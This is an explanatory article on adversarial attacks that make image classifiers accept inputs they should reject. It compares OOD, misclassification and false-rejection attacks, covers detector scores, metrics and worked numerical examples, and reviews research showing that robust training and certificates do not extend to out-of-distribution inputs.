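# Adversarial attacks on inputs a model should reject: how they differ from misclassification attacks, and what that means for safety

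## Classifiers that can decline to answer

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. Much of the research concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. An ordinary classifier cannot reject an input. In a misclassification attack, the attacker starts with an input that belongs to one of the classes, such as a photograph of a stop sign, and changes it until the classifier gives it the wrong label. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) attack, the attacker starts with an input that belongs to none of the classes, such as a company logo, and changes it until a system that should reject it gives it a label with high confidence.

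### From scores to probabilities

Take a neural network that reads traffic signs from a car's camera and has just three classes: stop, yield and speed limit. For each image the network computes one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit means a better match. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by the formula

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zₖ is the logit of class k. Logits of 6, 0 and −2 become probabilities of about 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.03%, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one.

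Because of the division, the probabilities always add up to 1. A network shown a company logo still spreads the full 100% over stop, yield and speed limit, since it has no option for "none of these". The split is often lopsided, because the exponential function grows so fast that a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the largest probability it assigned averaged 91%.

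Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying an input by a large enough factor almost always makes a ReLU network assign one class a probability close to 1. These common networks are built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity, and stays there. In that region one logit almost always grows faster than the rest, so the probability of that class approaches 1. The theorem does not directly cover images, because it requires inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values cannot. The paper also proves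 that radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, give all classes nearly equal probability far from those examples. Overconfidence far from the data therefore depends on the architecture and is not inherent to classification.

### Inputs with no right label

An in-distribution input resembles the model's training data and has a correct label among the model's classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another source and has no correct label among those classes. For a model that reads road signs, a photograph of a yield sign is in-distribution and the logo on the side of a van is OOD. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines OOD data as coming from a different source and having a separate set of labels. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a source as OOD if nearly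 all of its probability falls in a region where the training distribution has almost none.

A stop sign in thick fog is a harder case because it may look like nothing in the training set, yet "stop" is still the right answer. Researchers call this covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count such inputs as in-distribution, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog, whereas Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, treats dog breeds missing from the training set as OOD. Zhang and colleagues' label-based definition is more useful for studying attacks because it separates the foggy stop sign, which a system can label correctly, from the logo, for which any label is a mistake.

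OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data, as a red octagonal logo or a parking sign would for the sign reader. Far OOD inputs, such as a page of text or a patch of carpet, differ from the training data in both subject and texture. Researchers use image datasets to represent both kinds. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists the usual choices for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Near OOD images come from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of object, and far OOD images come from sets of handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, measured the statistical distance between such datasets and found that detection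 tends to get harder as the distance shrinks.

### Scores and thresholds

The simplest remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a rule for rejecting inputs. The system computes a confidence score for each input, accepts the input and acts on its label if the score is above a threshold, and rejects the input if the score is below it. With a threshold of 0.9, the system accepts a stop sign that scores 0.997 and rejects a logo that scores 0.62. An OOD detector is a rule or model that scores inputs in this way and rejects those that look unlike the training data. Detectors differ mostly in the score they use.

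The oldest common score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It works better than one would expect from the 91% figure, because real digits tend to score even higher and a threshold only requires the two groups' scores to differ.

Energy, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement, uses the logits before softmax has rescaled them. In its simplest form it is

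E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and familiar inputs tend to have lower energy. The advantage lies in what softmax discards. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 11, 5 and 3 give exactly the same probabilities as 6, 0 and −2. Their energies differ: about −11 against −6. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on plant diseases, gives the same reason for preferring energy, namely that softmax normalises away the absolute size of the logits. In a real case from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a genuine image a largest probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, which no sensible threshold would separate. The negative energies, which serve as the confidence score, were 11.19 and 7.11.

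Distance scores use the network's late layers, which represent each image as a list of numbers called features. Images that the network treats alike have features that lie close together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance in this feature space from a new input to its k-th nearest training example. As Heng and Soh describe it in *Know When to Abstain* (2025), the Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the closest class average, adjusted for how widely the features spread in each direction.

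### Measuring a detector

Suppose the sign reader's developers test it on 100 photographs of signs and 100 logos, and set the threshold so that 95 of the signs pass. The miss rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts, so if 30 of the logos also pass, the miss rate is 30%.

The 95% acceptance rate for genuine inputs is a convention. It is practical because developers can set the threshold using in-distribution data alone. They have plenty of sign photographs but can never collect everything that is not a sign. Fixing the rate also makes detectors comparable, since each rejects 5% of genuine inputs and the better one accepts fewer OOD inputs. There is no particular reason to use 95% in a car, which would then discard one genuine sign in twenty.

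Papers often report the miss rate as "FPR at 95% TPR", the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but the label's meaning depends on which inputs count as positives. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as the positives, so their figure is the miss rate. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their figure is the share of genuine inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones.

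AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random in-distribution input above a random OOD input, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. If three signs score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two logos score 0.80 and 0.30, the sign scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (all but 0.60 against 0.80), so the AUROC is 83%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is how it could be 90% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's noise experiment even though the classifier's average confidence on the noise was 91%.

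Zhang and colleagues compared around 40 methods and found that none came out ahead on every dataset. Their AUROC figures for four basic scores, on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, look like this:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
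| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |

The nearest-neighbour score is the best in both CIFAR-10 columns, but on near ImageNet inputs it does worse than the plain largest probability, and the Mahalanobis score is close to guessing. The wide gap between near and far inputs on ImageNet should be read with care, because Zhang and colleagues sorted those datasets by how hard they were to detect. For CIFAR-10 they sorted by content, and the gap is smaller. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the largest probability does slightly worse on far inputs (77.8%) than on near ones (80.3%). Nearer inputs were harder to detect in a test on text, though. Hendrycks and Gimpel used a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text to tell newspaper words from other writing, and the AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs,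 whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

Changing how a classifier scores inputs can also improve the miss rate but worsen the AUROC. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on images of textures, scoring inputs by energy instead of the largest probability cut the miss rate from 59% to 53% but lowered the AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. A deployed system runs at one threshold, so the miss rate at that threshold matters more for safety.

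Both measures depend heavily on which OOD data the tester picks. Liang and colleagues built ODIN, a detector that softens the softmax and changes each input slightly to raise the network's confidence before scoring it. This change tends to raise confidence more for in-distribution images. With one CIFAR-10 network and one set of OOD images, ODIN cut the miss rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. When the same type of network was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on a resized version of those OOD images, the miss rate was still 44.3%, down from 82.2%. They tuned the method on 1,000 images from each OOD collection, an advantage a deployed system would not have, though they report that the choice of tuning images mattered little.

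A model can do well on average and still fail badly on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing, which is one of the easiest tasks in the field. The AUROC was 97%, yet the network still classified some items of clothing as digits with very high confidence. Nobody had altered those images. In November 2026, Valdenegro-Toro concluded that OOD detection "is not a solved problem".

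### Rejecting, abstaining and deferring

A threshold on a confidence score can serve different purposes, and the literature has three designs that are easy to confuse.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector judges whether an input comes from the distribution the classifier was trained on. It should reject the logo and accept the stop sign, even a muddy one that the classifier may well get wrong.

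In selective classification, a system answers only when its answer is likely to be right. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, describes it as abstaining when confidence is low, and adds that someone can manipulate the confidence signal to hide errors or deny service. Performance is measured by coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those it answers. Suppose the sign reader gets 50 of 1,000 signs wrong. If it abstains on the 200 signs with the lowest scores and 8 errors remain among the other 800, coverage is 80% and selective risk has dropped from 5% to 1%. Heng and Soh used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to derive the best possible score for deciding when to abstain. The score is how probable the input is among those the classifier gets right, divided by how probable it is among those it gets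 wrong. Under that rule, the sign reader may have to abstain on the muddy stop sign, and it should abstain on the logo, since every label for it is wrong. But Heng and Soh point out that most evaluations draw their test data from the same distribution as the training data, so good results are weak evidence of how a system handles inputs like the logo.

Deferral means passing an input to a person or another model instead of acting on the first model's answer. Any of the rules above can trigger it. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced, the rule also takes account of how good the expert is. Training minimises the total over all examples of

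(1 − s) × (cost of the model's error) + s × (cost of the expert's error),

where s is 1 if the system passes the example on and 0 if it answers. Put a fixed penalty in place of the expert's error and the formula becomes ordinary rejection, so rejection is the special case of an expert who is equally good at everything. Real experts are not. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. A rejection rule would send those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, a deferral rule keeps them with the model, low confidence and all.

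The formula requires a correct label for each training example, so that both the model and the expert can be judged against it. A logo has no correct label among the sign classes. A deferral rule trained only on signs therefore cannot learn how well a human operator would handle a logo, and whether it passes the logo to the operator depends on how the rule happens to generalize beyond its training data.

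### How an attacker changes an input

Training a neural network involves repeatedly computing how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. The same calculation can show how a small change in each pixel would change any output. An attacker can use these numbers, called the gradient, to work out which direction to change each pixel.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first picks a number to raise. In a misclassification attack this may be the probability of a wrong class. Against an OOD detector it is the detector's own score, as Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, note in their survey. The attacker then repeats a short loop:

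1. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to the pixels.
2. Move every pixel by a small fixed step, up or down, in whichever direction raises the number.
3. Pull back any pixel that has strayed too far from its original value. This is the projection.

PGD developed from the fast gradient sign method, which is older and takes a single large step. *Soft Adversarial Training Can Retain Natural Accuracy* (2022) describes PGD as the stronger of the two.

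The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. It usually applies to each pixel separately, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, move by at most 8. Other versions limit the total change over the whole image. Hein and colleagues used a far larger budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, with steps of 0.0075, so 40 steps are just enough to move a pixel to the edge of the budget. They used 40 steps in training and 200 in testing.

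This form of PGD needs the gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model. Under what Sehwag and colleagues call white-box access, the attacker has the classifier, any defences around it, and the training and test data. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read the returned probabilities, and has to estimate the gradient from many queries. Researchers mostly test defences under white-box access, since a defence that relies on secrecy may fail once its design is known. In an illustration from Sehwag and colleagues, the attack raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on OOD images from 0.53 to 1.00 and made it label every one of them "cat".

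In adversarial training, the best-known defence, developers run PGD on each batch of training images and then train the network on the altered images with their original, correct labels. Karunanayake and colleagues write this as a min-max problem: finding the weights that give the lowest average error when an attacker has chosen the worst change within the budget for every input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this method with a theorem from optimisation, which shows that the gradient at the worst-case input is a valid direction for improving the worst case, at least for smooth functions. The method requires much more computation than ordinary training, because a 40-step attack adds 40 gradient computations to every training step.

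Adversarial training also needs a correct label for each image, and an OOD input does not have one. Hein and colleagues used a method that does not need labels for OOD inputs. They generated noise images, used PGD to find the point near each one where the network was most confident, and trained the network to be less confident there. When they trained on the noise images without the PGD step, the network still gave high-confidence answers to slightly altered noise. With the PGD step, confidence fell on both noise and photographs from unrelated datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

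## What each attack must achieve

PGD can optimize any differentiable function of the input, so the same loop can carry out a misclassification attack, an OOD attack or a false-rejection attack. The attacks differ in the input the attacker starts with and the condition that counts as success. In a false-rejection attack, for example, the attacker starts with an in-distribution input, such as a real stop sign, and changes it until the system rejects or defers it.

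### Three goals in one notation

Let x be the original input, δ the attacker's change, f(x) the classifier's label, c(x) the confidence score and τ the threshold, so that the system accepts x when c(x) ≥ τ. The attacker may use any δ that moves no pixel by more than ε and leaves a valid image. The goals are:

- Misclassification: given an in-distribution x with correct label y, find δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y.
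- OOD: given an OOD x with c(x) < τ, find δ such that c(x + δ) ≥ τ.
- False rejection: given an in-distribution x with c(x) ≥ τ, find δ such that c(x + δ) < τ.

The misclassification goal involves the correct label, and the OOD and false-rejection goals involve the threshold instead of a label. A targeted attack, which aims for a particular label t, adds the condition f(x + δ) = t. Some papers minimise the change instead of fixing a budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), for instance, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output t, and sets no condition on confidence.

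OOD and false-rejection attacks push the same score in opposite directions. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) defines both for any detector. An OOD attack raises the score of an OOD input as far as the budget allows, and a false-rejection attack lowers the score of an in-distribution input. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) uses a single formula for both directions. The attacker minimises γ × U(x + δ), where U is the model's uncertainty and γ is 1 to make the model overconfident or −1 to make it underconfident. The paper classes overconfidence attacks as a threat to a system's integrity, like misclassification attacks, and underconfidence attacks as a threat to its availability.

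*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates two attacks with a mailbox and a stop sign. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) attack, the detector accepts the mailbox and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In the false-rejection attack, the detector rejects a real stop sign, and the system never takes the correct action. The paper measures a detector's error as the average of two worst-case rates: the share of in-distribution inputs that some allowed change causes it to reject, and the share of OOD inputs that some allowed change causes it to accept. If an attacker can get the system to reject 40 of 100 signs and accept 90 of 100 logos, the error is 65%.

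| | Misclassification | OOD | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A stop sign | A logo | A stop sign |
| Correct response | Label it "stop" | Reject it | Accept it and label it "stop" |
| Success condition | Any wrong label | Confidence at or above the threshold | Confidence below the threshold |
| What the attacker can choose | The change and, if targeted, the wrong label | The starting image, the change and, if targeted, the label | The change |
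| What the operator sees | A wrong answer, if anyone checks it | A confident answer and no warning | More rejected inputs to review |

An attacker who can choose the starting image has an advantage that ε does not measure. Making a car misread a particular stop sign requires working with that sign, but an attacker who wants the car to see a stop sign where there is none can try many logos and keep the one that initially scores highest as a stop sign. Sehwag and colleagues allow any starting input, even random noise. They still limit the size of the change in most of their tests, partly because the attacker may need to preserve what the image shows, and partly to measure how close successful attacks lie to ordinary OOD inputs.

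The attacks also differ in whether monitoring a model's accuracy would reveal them. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a lender that approves loans when its model is confident the applicant will repay. If the lender monitors the model's accuracy, it will see a drop during a wave of misclassification attacks. It will see no drop if an attack changes only the model's confidence. Monitoring accuracy also misses OOD attacks, because accuracy is measured only on inputs that have a correct label.

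False rejections are easier to notice, because people have to deal with them. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, give the example of a hospital whose system asks for more tests when it is unsure of a diagnosis. An attacker who raises uncertainty for every patient can overload the hospital without knowing any medicine. A subtler attacker could avoid pushing every score in the same direction. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) includes an attack that picks a random confidence level for each input without changing the predicted label. It does less damage than the paper's strongest attack but is harder to predict.

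### Scoring an attack when no label is right

Accuracy can measure how well a misclassification attack works. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 signs correctly before an attack and 10 afterwards, the attack caused the drop. Accuracy can't measure an attack that uses 100 logos, because no sign label is correct for a logo, so the classifier gets none right before or after the attack.

Counting changed labels does not measure an attack's success either. An attacker who changes a logo's label from "yield" to "speed limit" at 50% confidence has achieved nothing if the system rejects the logo both before and after the change. An untargeted OOD attack has no goal against a classifier that cannot reject inputs, because the classifier already gives every logo a wrong label.

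One alternative measure is the rejection rate, the share of OOD inputs whose largest class probability stays below the threshold. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) report it in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*. The rejection rate equals 100% minus the miss rate, so if 30 of 100 logos pass before the attack and 98 pass afterwards, it falls from 70% to 2%.

Sehwag and colleagues use only targeted attacks, partly because OOD inputs have no correct label. They measure success by how many inputs end up in the target class. The target is either a random class other than the one the model already predicted or the class it considered least likely, so no input counts as a success before it is attacked. The weakness of this measure is that an input can reach the target class with too little confidence to pass a threshold. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, they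 got 29% of noise images into the target class, but at an average confidence of only 0.32.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they make the goals easy to compare. Take a classifier with two classes, stop and yield, and let g be the stop logit minus the yield logit. The label is "stop" when g is positive and "yield" when it is negative. With two classes, softmax simplifies to the sigmoid function, and the larger probability is

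sigmoid(|g|) = 1 / (1 + exp(−|g|)).

If the threshold is 0.95, the system accepts an input when |g| is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. It rejects any input with g between −2.94 and 2.94. The decision boundary, where the two classes tie, is in the middle of this range, at g = 0.

Suppose g is a weighted sum of 1,000 image features, plus a constant, and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who moves each feature by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts g by 0.02ε per feature. These shifts all have the same sign, so they add up to 1,000 × 0.02ε = 20ε.

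A clean stop sign has g = 4, which gives a confidence of 98%. A logo has g = 0.3, a confidence of 57%, and the system rejects it. The attacker needs these changes:

| Goal | g at the start | g needed | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system reject the stop sign | 4 | Below 2.94 | 0.05 |
| Make it accept the logo | 0.3 | 2.94 | 0.13 |
| Change the stop sign's label to "yield" | 4 | Below 0 | 0.20 |
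| Make it accept the stop sign as "yield" | 4 | −2.94 | 0.35 |

Without a threshold, a budget just over 0.20 is enough to make the system classify the stop sign as a yield sign. With the threshold, the same change leaves g just below 0 and the confidence near 50%, so the system rejects the image. The attacker needs 0.35 to get the sign accepted as "yield", because g has to cross the whole rejection zone. The logo starts inside that zone, so the attacker only has to move it out through the nearer side. Getting it accepted as "yield" would take a slightly larger budget, 0.16.

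Raising the threshold makes false acceptances harder to cause and false rejections easier. At 0.97, the attacker needs 0.16 to get the logo accepted as "stop" and 0.37 to get the stop sign accepted as "yield", but only 0.03 to get the stop sign rejected.

The example shows one way an OOD attack can be easier, but it doesn't prove that OOD attacks always are. The logo is easy to attack because the model's confidence in it starts low, which can also be true of an in-distribution input. For example, the classifier might mistake a muddy yield sign for a stop sign at g = 0.3. The system would reject the sign at first, but an attacker could get the mistake accepted with the same change of 0.13. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack covers this case. It raises the model's confidence when the label is wrong, lowers it when the label is right, and shrinks any step that would change the label. In their illustration,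 a network trained on ImageNet ends up more confident that a pair of binoculars is a tank than that a real tank is one. They point out that such changes can be smaller than those of a misclassification attack, which has to push the input across the decision boundary.

The straight-line formula for g is also a simplification, because real networks respond more strongly to changes around some inputs than others. If a change of ε around the logo moved g by only 5ε, the attacker would need an ε of 0.53 to get the logo accepted, more than for any goal in the table. A detector that measures distance from the training data would not depend on g alone, so the order of difficulty could change again.

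### What a threshold stops

A misclassification attack succeeds as soon as the label changes, and any high confidence is a by-product, so some attacks stop there. Sehwag and colleagues use a loss function from the Carlini–Wagner attack, in which κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed all the others before a larger gap gains the attacker nothing. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that at the default κ = 0, attacked inputs generally land close to the decision boundary, and that high-confidence ones lie further away. In the worked example, κ = 0 corresponds to the change of 0.20 and κ = 2.94 to the change of 0.35.

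PGD usually runs for all its steps, so it often overshoots the boundary and produces high confidence even though the attacker did not aim for it. Ledda and colleagues describe two stages in an attack on a model that averages many predictions. The predictions disagree more and more until the label flips, then converge on the wrong class. A threshold can catch an attack that ends near the flip but is unlikely to catch one that continues well past it.

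*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often attacks that change a classifier's label also get past a confidence threshold. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, its confidence score was its largest softmax probability, and the threshold accepted 95% of clean images. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, succeeded in changing the label of every image, but only 40% of the attacked images passed the threshold. PGD with a budget of 8/255 changed nearly every label, and 99% of its images passed. The threshold stopped fewer DeepFool images on CIFAR-100, where 71% passed. This is probably because the classifier is less sure of clean images when it has a hundred classes, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to be lower.

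Models can even be more confident on images attacked with PGD than on clean ones. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested how well the largest softmax probability separates attacked images from clean ones, counting higher confidence as a sign of a clean image. At a budget of 2/255 the AUROC was 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the attacked images tended to have the higher confidence.

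An attacker who knows about the threshold can also aim for confidence directly. Ordinary PGD lowers the probability of the correct class. It could reduce "stop" to 0% on a stop sign but leave "yield" and "speed limit" at 50% each, and a threshold of 0.9 would reject the image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, therefore raise the probability of whichever wrong class is most probable. They set the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They calculate the error rate only over test images that pass the threshold either clean or after the attack.

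Researchers disagree about whether rejecting an attacked stop sign counts as an error. Stutz and colleagues do not count it, because the system has avoided acting on a wrong label, while Chen and colleagues do, because a slightly altered stop sign is still a stop sign. Which measure suits a system depends on what happens after a rejection. If a doctor reviews each rejected case, Stutz and colleagues' measure is reasonable. If a car drives on, rejecting the sign may be as bad as misreading it.

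In an OOD attack, the attacker's goal is to get past the threshold. Sehwag and colleagues point out that producing a high-confidence answer and getting past a confidence-based detector are the same task. Zeng and colleagues do this by repeatedly moving the image a small step towards whichever class the model currently scores highest. They expect this to take a shorter path than a targeted attack, whose chosen class may be further away.

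A claim that a detector "resists adversarial attacks" can therefore mean that it flags in-distribution images altered to fool the classifier, which is what Lorenz and colleagues tested, or that it still rejects OOD images altered to fool the detector itself. A detector that does well on one of these tests may still fail the other.

### False familiarity and false novelty

*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) directly compares OOD and false-rejection attacks. Open-set recognition is a form of OOD detection that detects objects from classes the system never saw in training. The paper calls an attack that makes a new class look known "false familiarity", and one that makes a known class look new "false novelty".

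The experiments used a network trained on 20 of the 200 classes in TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The other 180 classes served as the novel ones. The confidence score was the largest logit, which separated known from novel images with an AUROC of 83% when there was no attack.

Which attack reduced the AUROC more depended on what the attacker knew. An uninformed attacker cannot tell which images are novel, so it applies the same attack to all of them. False novelty then reduced the AUROC more than false familiarity at the same budget. An informed attacker changes only the novel images in a false familiarity attack and only the known ones in a false novelty attack. In this case, false familiarity reduced the AUROC more. With many small steps and a budget of 0.07 for both attacks, it cut the AUROC to 1%, against 6% for false novelty. At 1%, the detector almost always ranks a novel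 image as more familiar than a known one.

Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute the reversal to how easy it is to raise a logit. An uninformed false familiarity attack raises the scores of known and novel images together, which mostly preserves their order and therefore the AUROC. Lowering scores is harder, but it affects known images more than novel ones, which changes their order.

The uninformed result understates the danger of false familiarity in use, because AUROC ignores the fixed threshold that a deployed system applies to each score. In the informed tests, false familiarity could push the median score of novel images above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so more than half of those images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of clean known images. They would still pass if the attack also raised the scores of known images. An attacker therefore does not need to know which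 images are novel to get them accepted.

The comparison also depends on the choice of score. To lower the largest logit, the attacker has to lower every high logit, because otherwise the next highest becomes the largest. The largest softmax probability is easier to lower, since raising one rival class until it ties with the top one reduces that probability to 50% or less. Enevoldsen and colleagues worked mainly with the largest logit and tested one network on one dataset. They say that other scores still need testing.

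Stoica and colleagues tested more scores and found that neither raising nor lowering them always did more damage. On CIFAR-10 with the largest softmax probability and a budget of 4/255, raising the scores of OOD images cut the AUROC to 25%, while lowering those of in-distribution images cut it to 49%. In the worked example, by contrast, false rejection was the easiest goal. The stop sign there started only a little above the threshold, whereas trained networks often give clean images a confidence very close to 1, so the attacker has to lower it by more. Raising scores did more damage in most of their comparisons on undefended detectors. But on CIFAR-100 with the energy score and a budget of 8/255, lowering the scores of in-distribution images did slightly more, with an AUROC of 2% against 5%.

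## The view that attacks on inputs to be rejected are a separate threat

PGD can carry out both misclassification attacks and OOD attacks, but one defence may not stop both. Sehwag and colleagues argued in 2019 that the defences of the time could not, because researchers had built and tested them against attackers who start from in-distribution inputs. A real attacker can also start from OOD inputs.

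Suppose a developer uses adversarial training to protect the sign reader. PGD starts from each training photograph, so the network learns to give the right label throughout a small region around it. The protection usually extends to new photographs of signs because they resemble the training photographs. But a car's camera also captures shop fronts, adverts and stickers. The developer never trained the network on the regions around those images, and an attacker can start from any such image. Sehwag and colleagues attacked working systems this way, making a commercial content filter label harmless pictures as explicit and a sign reader classify printed logos as road signs.

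The argument supports the modest claim that developers have to test OOD attacks separately, because results on attacked signs are a poor guide to results on attacked logos. It also supports the bolder claim that robustness to misclassification attacks does not carry over to OOD attacks at all.

### The 2019 tests of robustly trained classifiers

Sehwag and colleagues tested 11 networks, each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For each training set they used five sources of OOD images. Two were the other training sets. The other three were VOC12 (photographs of everyday objects), 10,000 photographs from an internet image service, and 10,000 images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel is a random value around mid-grey. They made sure the photographs showed none of the classes the network had been trained on. An attack again counted as successful if the network assigned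 the image to the target class.

Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the starting image made little difference. Attacks from in-distribution and OOD images both approached 100% success within a budget of 8/255. A gap opened when they attacked a network with adversarial training for that same budget:

| Starting images | Random target, 8/255 | Least likely target, 8/255 | Random target, 16/255 | Least likely target, 16/255 |
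|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (in-distribution) | 22.9% | 5.1% | 65.6% | 48.6% |
| MNIST digits | 5.1% | 0% | 11.9% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 83.8% | 53.9% |
| Internet photographs | 46.3% | 12.2% | 83.9% | 63.7% |
| VOC12 | 54.9% | 11.3% | 91.0% | 74.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 87.9% | 7.1% | 100% | 100% |

With random targets at 8/255, attacks starting from VOC12 photographs succeeded 2.4 times as often as those starting from CIFAR-10 images, and attacks starting from noise nearly four times as often. The gap was far larger on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where attacks starting from digits succeeded 1.5% of the time and those from every other source at least 95% of the time. Even when the target was the least likely digit, at least 92% of attacks from each OOD source succeeded.

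A third network was trained on ImageNet with a defence called adversarial logit pairing. Attacks starting from ImageNet pictures already succeeded 99% of the time, so this network can't be used to test whether robustness carries over to inputs a model should reject.

Some of the results support the opposite conclusion. Attacks on the CIFAR-10 network succeeded much less often when they started from digits (5.1%) than from CIFAR-10 images (22.9%). Attacks from noise reached the least likely class only 7% of the time. But they reached random targets, drawn from the nine classes the network did not already predict, 87.9% of the time, so they must have reached the other eight of these classes about 98% of the time. The attacker could therefore give a noise image almost any label except one, and at 16/255 could give it that label as well.

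The clearest counter-example involves MagNet, a defence that rejects inputs its autoencoder rebuilds badly. The autoencoder is a network trained to compress and rebuild images like those in the training set. On MNIST, attacks that took MagNet into account succeeded for 32% of the digits they started from, but for at most 1.2% of the images from any OOD source. The rebuilding error for OOD images was about ten times the rejection threshold, and the attacker could not bring it down while also reaching the target class. Darkening the images first, to resemble the black background of a digit, raised the success rate to at most 12%. An attacker who starts far from the training data is therefore at a disadvantage when the defence measures that distance well. MagNet did not measure it well on CIFAR-10, where attacks starting from OOD photographs and noise succeeded at least 92% of the time, slightly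 more often than attacks starting from CIFAR-10 images.

### Why a certificate does not cover a logo

Sehwag and colleagues also attacked networks that had a certified guarantee. The training method, convex outer polytope relaxation, computes a region that contains every output the network could produce for a training image if each pixel moved by up to ε. The region is larger than necessary, which makes it possible to find the worst output in it efficiently. If the correct class still has the largest logit at that output, no attack within that limit can change the image's label. Training adjusts the weights to make this true for as many training images as possible.

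On an MNIST network trained this way for a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time when they started from digits, 72.1% when they started from ImageNet pictures, and 79.0% when they started from noise.

These results do not contradict the proof. A certificate covers one input and the region around it. When developers report that they could certify 95% of their test images, that figure is a fair estimate only for new images from the same source, because the test images are a sample from that source.

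A developer could run the same calculation on a logo, but it would only guarantee that the logo keeps its wrong label. In the worked example with two classes, a change of ε moves g, the stop logit minus the yield logit, by at most 20ε. The logo starts at g = 0.3, so its label is guaranteed to stay "stop" for any ε below 0.015. A useful certificate would show that g stays below 2.94, the point at which the system accepts the logo. In the example, that holds for any ε below about 0.13. This certificate limits the system's confidence instead of fixing the label, and training on signs does not strengthen it.

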